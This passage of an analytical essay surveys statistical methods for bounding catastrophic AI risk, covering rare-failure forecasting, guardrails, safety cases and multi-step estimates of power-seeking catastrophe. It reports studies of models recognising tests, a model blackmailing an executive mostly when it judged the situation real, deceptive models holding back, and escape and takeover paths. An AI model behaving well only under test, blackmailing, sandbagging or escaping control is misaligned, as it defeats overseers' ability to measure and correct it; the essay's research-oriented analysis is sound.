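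The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −13.8 and −9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. The method assumes that the logarithm shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. That gives about −6.1 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, or elicitation probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample instead of using two points.

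To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the right answer, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger.

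The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. Their predictions from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20.

Another experiment measured how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. When no instructions in the small sample made the model more likely than not to choose such an option, the forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was off by 14 percentage points on average.

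These are good results for a method that predicts unseen failures, but they are forecasts, not upper bounds. They have no stated confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. The forecasts can be relied on only if the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers, and the regular pattern begins within the small sample and continues beyond it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for the probability that the model gives useful instructions for causing harm.

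The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a few thousand times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot. They couldn't check this because measuring the right answer at that scale would take too much compute, and a line that fits well up to 100,000 queries might bend beyond that point.

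### Robots, cars and the gap between simulation and reality

A self-driving car faces a much more varied distribution of situations than a chatbot given a list of queries, and testing every rare situation on real roads would be slow and dangerous. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive an upper bound on failure for AI systems that control physical machines. Most of the tests would be run in simulation, so the bound has to allow for the differences between simulation and reality.

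They define the residual risk as the average failure rate over all the scenarios that a machine meets, weighted by how often each occurs. To show that the risk is below a threshold θ, it is enough to show that

test failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ

The sampling error comes from testing only some of the simulated scenarios. The system gap is the error from any difference between the simulated and real machines, and the environment gap is the error from any difference between the simulated and real worlds.

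Suppose the threshold is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, and 100,000 simulated scenarios produce no failures. The rule of three limits the sampling error to three in 100,000. If each of the two gaps adds at most two in 100,000, the total is at most seven in 100,000 and the machine passes. But if the environment gap could be as large as one in 1,000, the machine can't pass however many simulations people run.

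He and his colleagues also describe a way to combine proof with testing. Engineers would first use formal methods to verify that the machine is safe in some set of ordinary scenarios, and then test only the rest. If the verified set covers 99% of what the machine encounters, a failure rate of at most 3/n in the remaining 1% means an overall rate of at most 0.03/n. The same number of tests then gives a sampling bound 100 times lower.

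The proposal contains no measured bound for any machine. It includes examples of thresholds that people might aim for, such as one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. The inequality is simple and correct, but its usefulness depends on finding limits for the two gaps, which He and colleagues describe as an open problem. They also assume that engineers can model how often each scenario occurs and can describe a reasonable worst case where people might deliberately interfere. The proposal does not cover hardware attacks or malware.

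Changes to the machine or its surroundings require more work. He and his colleagues think engineers could update the simulated environment occasionally, because most of the real environment changes slowly. After a software update, however, engineers would have to establish the bound again, because one update can greatly change the machine's behaviour.

### A bound for each action

A system could also estimate the risk of each action just before taking it and refuse those too likely to cause harm. Assessing one action in one situation may be easier than assessing every situation at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines when such an estimate can be an upper bound on the risk.

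Bengio and colleagues start with a collection of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability. As data come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these estimates could be dangerous if the true theory still has a low probability, so they use the highest estimate from any theory that remains plausible.

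Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the chance of harm under them is zero, 1% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is about 0.2%. If all three theories count as plausible, the upper bound is 80% and the system refuses to act. If the third is excluded as too improbable, the bound is 1%.

The difficulty is to decide which theories to exclude. Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. They prove that if

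α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set forever. Whenever it is in the set, the highest estimate can't be lower than the true probability of harm. This holds even if the data are not independent or the situation changes over time, as long as the true theory describes those changes.

They prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. One multiplies each theory's current probability by its estimate of harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's estimate. After enough data, this estimate is also an upper bound. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so it alone can't show whether the bound already holds.

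Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. An agent could pull an arm up to 25 times per game and had to learn how the payouts worked. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the machine, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about one in 20,000.

When α was close to zero, the agent hardly ever died, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. It then usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So, at least in this game, the guarantee holds at values of α that make the agent too cautious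 to be of much use.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of one, because the risks add up over many actions. If every pull carried a 10% risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is in the collection and has a prior probability above zero. Choosing a safe α also requires a lower limit on that probability. The guarantee further assumes that someone can calculate the probabilities accurately, which is hard when the theories describe the real world rather than a toy machine. A neural network could approximate them, but the proof doesn't cover the network's errors.

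The bound also depends on a suitable definition of harm. One theory might define harm by what actually happens and another by what the sensors record. While the sensors work, no amount of data can distinguish between these theories. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both in the plausible set until the sensors first fail, so the guardrail could still block an attempt to tamper with the sensors if the true theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate.

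## Whether statistical assurance can cover advanced AI

Every statistical bound on failure depends on assumptions about the tests. If an assumption is slightly wrong for a customer-service chatbot, customers get somewhat more bad answers than the company expected. A system that could cause a catastrophe needs a far lower bound, and there a small doubt about one assumption can matter more than all the test results.

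### When use differs from testing

Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The test miles would then have been driven in traffic conditions that no longer exist. Powerful AI could change its surroundings much more than a car does, so the paper advises assuming that conditions will drift away from those in the tests. Attackers make the problem worse by choosing the situations the AI faces.

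Limited drift can raise the failure rate only by a limited amount, however. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. If testing bounds a system's failure rate at one in 10,000 uses and k is five, the rate in use is at most one in 2,000.

No value of k works for situations that never came up in testing, so a cautious developer can assume the system always fails in them. If they make up 1% of use, the bound rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The developer can lower the bound again by having the system hand new situations to a person. If it does this 99 times out of 100, it acts alone in a new situation in 0.01% of uses, and the bound falls to about 0.02%.

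Statistical assurance works well for a machine that sorts parcels. It helps less with a general AI, because people want it to handle new problems. It also doesn't help with the situation that matters most for catastrophe, when a system has a real opportunity to take control, because no test has included that situation.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in the tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people.

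A model can behave very differently when it recognises a test. In one version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the same details of a run could have affected both what the model said and what it did. But a tester who saw only the runs the model called tests would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the runs it called real by a factor of more than eight.

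If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 of 3,000 clean tests could have revealed a failure. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, a clean record supports no bound on its failure rate in use.

The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. One approach is to build tests from records of real use, which makes them harder to recognise. Another is to assume that the model wants to cause harm, tell it to try to get past the safeguards, and measure how often it succeeds. It then doesn't matter whether the model recognises the test, provided that it tries as hard as it can.

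A deceptive model might hold back, so testers would also need other attackers that are at least as capable. That may be possible for today's models, but it will be difficult for the first model that is better at such attacks than any person or earlier system.

### When nobody can try out the harm

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he thinks the company relies too heavily on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

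Nuclear engineers can't cause meltdowns to measure how often they happen, so they estimate the probability from the smaller failures that would have to come first, such as a stuck valve or a pump without power. The same method could work for AI. If a catastrophe can happen only after a system escapes from its computing environment, the probability of catastrophe is at most the probability of escape, and testers can study escape attempts without endangering the world.

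Testers can also divide the path into steps. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a system tries to escape, a one-in-100 chance that an attempt succeeds, and a one-in-10 chance that nobody stops the system after it succeeds. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three happen. If testers can't measure the last step, they can assume it is certain, which raises the result to one in 100,000.

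Each probability has to take the earlier steps into account. A system that waits until the safeguards are weak will succeed more often than one that tries at a random moment. If testers know only how often each safeguard fails on an ordinary day, and not how the failures are related, they can't multiply the rates to get the chance that all the safeguards fail together. They can conclude only that this chance is no higher than the lowest rate.

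Testers can study the later steps by causing the earlier ones on purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its restricted research systems. These tests provide evidence about what would happen if a model tried to escape, so testers don't have to wait for one to try on its own.

The method covers only the paths that somebody has listed, and a system might cause a catastrophe without escaping, for example by persuading people to act for it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also means that nobody can use the record of escapes to claim a very low rate. OpenAI has since changed its safeguards, so the count of clean tests has to start again.

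### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful analysis of every step may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument about its risk is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability people need is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

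This is why a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in 100,000 if the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed and the risk is then 1%:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

Nearly all the risk comes from the second term. Even if more tests lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Only a better argument, or a reason to think a flaw would be harmless, could lower the total much further.

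Flaws are common enough that 0.1% is a modest figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1 to 2% of doses given are wrong.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

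The physicists' argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the Moon despite billions of years of natural collisions. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

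A safety argument can be flawed even when the technology is safe. P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is roughly the risk we would estimate if we had never seen the argument. Many people would put it very low for a particle collider, although Ord and colleagues think even that needs a substantive defence. For superintelligence, people disagree about this number. For someone who puts the risk at 50% without a sound safety argument, a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed leaves a risk of one in 2,000.

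A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each of two independent arguments has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, the contribution of flawed arguments to the total risk falls to one in 100 million. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and separately that black holes which didn't evaporate would already have destroyed certain dense stars. For AI, an argument from tests and an argument from reading a model's written reasoning share a weakness, because both fail if the model is good at deceiving people.

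The formula also applies to mathematical proofs. A sound proof makes P(X|A) zero for the harm it covers, but the second term remains because the proof could rest on a false assumption, as the proofs behind some verified software did. If a proof about an AI system had a 1% chance of resting on a false assumption, and the risk of harm were 1% in that case, the total risk would be one in 10,000. People who reject statistical evidence because it leaves some doubt would have to reject proofs for the same reason.

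Ord and colleagues mention that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. Suppose an argument implies a 99.99% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The total risk is then about 92%. To stay above 99%, someone who accepts the 20% figure would have to be almost 99% sure that the argument is sound, which is a great deal of confidence in an argument with several disputed steps.

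### "The Alignment Trap"

All of this assumes that it is easier to show that failures are rare than to show that they never happen. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, disputes this. Yao claims that allowing a small error rate leaves the barrier to verification in place, and makes four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to follow any yes-or-no rule on a given set of inputs.
- It counts as safe only if someone has proved that no input can lead to a catastrophe.
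- A higher error rate never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
- As systems become more capable, the error rate that society will tolerate shrinks towards zero.

The proof starts with a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao imagines an AI system that receives values for the variables and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly.

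Yao then allows an error rate, but only one below 1/2ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ possible inputs, a system that fails on just one has an error rate of 1/2ᵐ. This allows no errors, so the second theorem restates the first.

Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion. That is below 1/2ᵐ, as the theorem requires, only if the input length m is 29 bits or less, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. A computer could try all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't apply to that error rate. Yao writes that such a tolerance falls "squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system", but the region shrinks as inputs get longer, so complex systems fall outside it.

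For those systems, a tester could use the rule of three. About three billion tests on random inputs without an error would support an upper bound of one in a billion on the error rate at 95% confidence, however long the inputs are. A safety bound doesn't require deciding whether an error rate is just above or just below a limit, which can still be very hard. The real difficulties are the ones already described, such as whether random inputs resemble those in use.

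Yao also offers a general theorem to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to any positive error rate. It concludes that acceptable systems have zero volume among all possible settings of a system's parameters, so someone picking settings at random would practically never find one. This can't be true for every error rate, because all systems are acceptable if the limit is 100%. The proof mistakenly treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. Yao's own experiment also found acceptable systems at a 1% limit, with 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) falling below it.

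In a note on worst and average cases, Yao acknowledges that people are happy to use methods that are fast in typical cases, even if they are slow in the worst case. But Yao thinks advanced AI is different because a capable system will search for the rare inputs that lead to failure, might deceive its testers, and could cause an irreversible disaster.

Those concerns are serious, but they involve a different kind of worst case. The theorem is about the systems that are hardest to verify, whereas a system that searches for rare failures is looking for the worst inputs. A system like the tic-tac-toe program could face the worst inputs every day and still be easy to verify. Yao's reasons for worrying about bad inputs are the familiar premises about search and having only one chance, and the complexity result adds no evidence for them.

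Yao ends with three options. Developers can limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk and rely on testing and monitoring, or find a new approach to safety. The second option is statistical assurance, so even Yao doesn't rule it out.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that don't depend on a model's behaviour in tests. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though testers had studied it for months. They propose a family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

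For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how toxic a proposed molecule can be. The world model would describe what the molecule does in the human body, and the verifier would approve the molecule only if its predicted toxicity stayed within the limit. People wouldn't have to trust the AI's motives or understand how it came up with the molecule.

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power increases. The estimate is a much weaker guarantee, because it may be unclear how close it is to the bound at any given moment.

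This approach deals directly with two of the difficulties of testing. A model gains nothing by recognising a test if the verifier checks every action, and people can calculate the consequences of a catastrophe without causing one. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show this with a simple case. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

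(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, that is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps.

The main criticism is that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model with the necessary rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They say that even a perfect model of physics couldn't be used to predict whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells, and they doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand.

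Their solution for human behaviour is to have the world model allow a range of behaviour rather than predict it exactly. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. This is sound, but if the range includes people who will misuse any useful advice, hardly any useful adviser will pass.

They also reply that an AI would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it seems because an AI could know enough to cause a disaster without anyone knowing enough to rule one out. A poisoner needs to know about only one poison, while someone who certifies a new chemical as safe has to consider everything it might do to the body. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't check.

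Proponents of world models reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then look for errors in those assumptions, which is much harder when they are hidden in training data.

The specification is a separate problem. Yao asks what a complete specification for not manipulating people would look like, and nobody has a good answer. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harmful advice from a chatbot is difficult to define, because the harm may depend on many facts about the user's life. They are more optimistic about narrow tasks such as avoiding collisions, for which engineers already write specifications. So the programme could provide strong guarantees for a robot or a drone long before it could for a general AI, the kind of system the argument for catastrophe is about.

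The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work under the heading "Guaranteed safety by design". That heading covers systems that meet a specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. But the document presents these as research programmes, and describes models based on physical laws as still hard to construct.

### What developers do now

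The 2026 edition is also mainly a list of things researchers should learn to measure. Bengio and colleagues want studies of how much a model increases an attacker's abilities, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also ask for clear limits on behaviour that undermines human control. These would be useful inputs to a risk estimate, but asking for a threshold does not show that a system stays below it.

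AI companies have started to use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a numerical bound, but it can also rest on expert judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

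The guidelines do involve some numbers. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. But a limit on how often a model recognises tests isn't a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

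*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes one proposal that addresses the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. Under this proposal, a second person looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond, and any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. This should catch some mistakes, but colleagues who use the same tests and work for the same company may share blind spots, so their approval is weaker evidence than a truly independent argument.

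In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. But he doubts they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. This is a structured judgement, and two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

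Some of these judgements could become numerical bounds. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that an outside group, Apollo Research, will assess at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose monitoring would catch half of all attempts and has caught none in a million independent sessions. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of six attempts per million sessions. That bound would be meaningful, but it would apply only to similar models in similar use, and someone would have to justify the claim that monitoring catches half of all attempts.

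Anthropic also relied on judgement in an October 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The company rated this risk as very low but not negligible. It argued that the model probably had no consistent harmful goals, and that the model would struggle to carry out a complicated plan without getting caught. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating.

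These are sensible reasons, and each is open to criticism and new evidence, unlike a figure that merely restates a belief in impossibility. But one reader could take "very low" to mean one in 100, and another could take it to mean one in a million. Anthropic would need to put a number on the rating before anyone could compare it with a limit such as Compton's three in a million.

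## Combining the premises into a risk estimate

Testers can estimate the risk of an escape by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and forecasters can do the same for the whole path to catastrophe. Readers can then identify the step they disagree with, which they can't do with Yampolskiy's single figure of more than 99%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He divided the path to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

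| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Overall result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
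| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six original numbers in place.

He gives reasons for each number. For example, he allows a 35% chance that step 4 won't happen, mainly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt people to respond. For step 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from disempowering humanity. But he thinks a world where power-seeking AI had done that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

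Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the result. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What happens when one step becomes certain

If an argument convinced Carlsmith that alignment is certain to be much harder, raising step 3 from 40% to 100%, the result would be about 13%. The last column of the table shows that no change to a single step can raise the result further. If steps 1, 2 and 3 were all certain, the result would be 25%. To reach 99%, all six steps would need probabilities of about 99.8%.

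The impossibility of proving AI safe doesn't justify raising the probability of step 3 to 100%. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would never seek power in unintended ways on any input from one that won't do so on the inputs it actually meets. He expects the first kind to be very difficult to build. Step 3 is about the second kind, and a theorem about worst cases doesn't settle how difficult that is to build. Carlsmith finds this much harder to judge, because it also depends on the system's abilities and on how people monitor it.

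Someone who became sure of step 3 might also have good reason to raise the probabilities of the later steps. Carlsmith's 65% for step 4 already assumes that alignment is much harder, so learning only that this is true shouldn't change the estimate. But the 65% is an average over different degrees of difficulty. Evidence that alignment is nearly impossible would rule out the milder cases, making serious failures both more likely and harder to correct.

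Here is an invented example that reproduces Carlsmith's numbers:

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Chance of step 4 | Chance of step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not much harder | 60% | – | – |
| Much harder | 30% | 55% | 20% |
| Nearly impossible | 10% | 95% | 75% |

With his numbers for steps 1, 2 and 6, this gives the same 5% as before. The probability of catastrophe rises to 13% if we learn only that alignment isn't in the top row, and to 35% if we learn that it is nearly impossible. Most of the remaining doubt is about steps 1 and 2. If those were also certain, the probability would be 68%.

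An argument that AI is uncontrollable could support an estimate much higher than 13%, but only if it showed that failures in ordinary use are likely and that people couldn't stop them from growing.

### Other people's numbers for the same steps

Other people have estimated the same six steps, including Thorstad and Tarsney and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The company Good Judgment also put the questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, some of whom were AI experts. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers as a team, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median forecasts.

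| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Tarsney | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
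| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, yet their overall estimate was only a fifth of his. They thought people would probably prevent the worst damage, and that even a trillion-dollar disaster would rarely disempower humanity. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%. If step 3, the difficulty of alignment, were certain and the other medians stayed the same, the product would still be only about 0.4%. Arguments about what happens after a failure would therefore probably change these forecasters' estimate more than arguments about whether alignment is hard.

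Their 40% for step 6 partly reflects a moral judgement about how bad it would be for humans to lose power. If a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe by definition, step 6 is certain, and the product of their medians rises to about 0.5%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their forecasts on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. This is a fair reason for caution about their numbers, but it applies to everyone else's numbers too, since nobody has a track record of forecasting the end of humanity.

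### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with an argument that has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which one of these premises could be false. "Destroy" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in the human population and a loss of people's ability to control their own destiny.

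They describe four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. To avoid counting the same good outcome twice, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each story is to succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. After estimating the chance that the first company sends one, you need the chance that the second does if the first doesn't.

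If s₁ to s₄ are the chances of success, each assuming that the earlier stories have failed, the probability of catastrophe is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Suppose someone gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 40% and oversight 30%. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 30%. The estimate for oversight has to assume that alignment has failed. If systems with bad goals would also be good at hiding them, that estimate might be only 5%, which would raise the probability of catastrophe to 41%. For that probability to reach 99% with all four chances equal, each could be only about 0.25%.

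Each of these numbers needs its own argument. For example, a ban might follow an accident, but a small accident probably wouldn't persuade governments to stop, and one large enough to persuade them is less likely. Cappelen and colleagues add that people would have to blame the AI itself and not think a small adjustment could have prevented the accident. They consider a period of thousands of years, so a ban would have to last that long, and their results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

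### Replies to the survival stories

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Humanity might survive because aligned AI systems restrain the misaligned ones, even if people can't. If we add this as a fifth story with a 25% chance, the 30% in the example falls to 23%. Any omitted story makes the original result too high, so Dung concludes that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk.

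Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it matters much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list will miss some reasons, but the estimate should still be fairly good. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because we know from long experience why people miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

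They also question how much safety a mixture of AI systems would bring. Suppose each superintelligence has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity might survive with about 60% of the world's resources. But they might fight instead, the misaligned systems might find it easy to kill people, and the aligned ones might be weaker because safety restricts what they can do.

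Svarc gives a different reply in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that AI systems, like states, could seek power and come into conflict with people without destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states are often peaceful because each can hurt the others, while people may have no way to hurt a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the comparison. They also say they never claimed that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed, only that their arguments should lower people's estimate of its chances. An argument can lower that estimate without coming close to showing that alignment will fail.

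### How the form of an argument affects the result

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won the following year. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and assigned him a 50% chance at each.

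Such estimates can go wrong by treating the stages as independent. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even. In the extreme case, a single hidden fact determines all six stages. If that fact has a 50% chance of being favourable, the chance of getting through all of them is also 50%, rather than the roughly 2% that six independent even chances would give.

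People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Suppose six steps each deserve 98%, but a cautious forecaster gives them 90%. The product falls from 89% to 53%. If the forecaster splits the same path into twelve steps and gives each 90%, the product falls to 28%.

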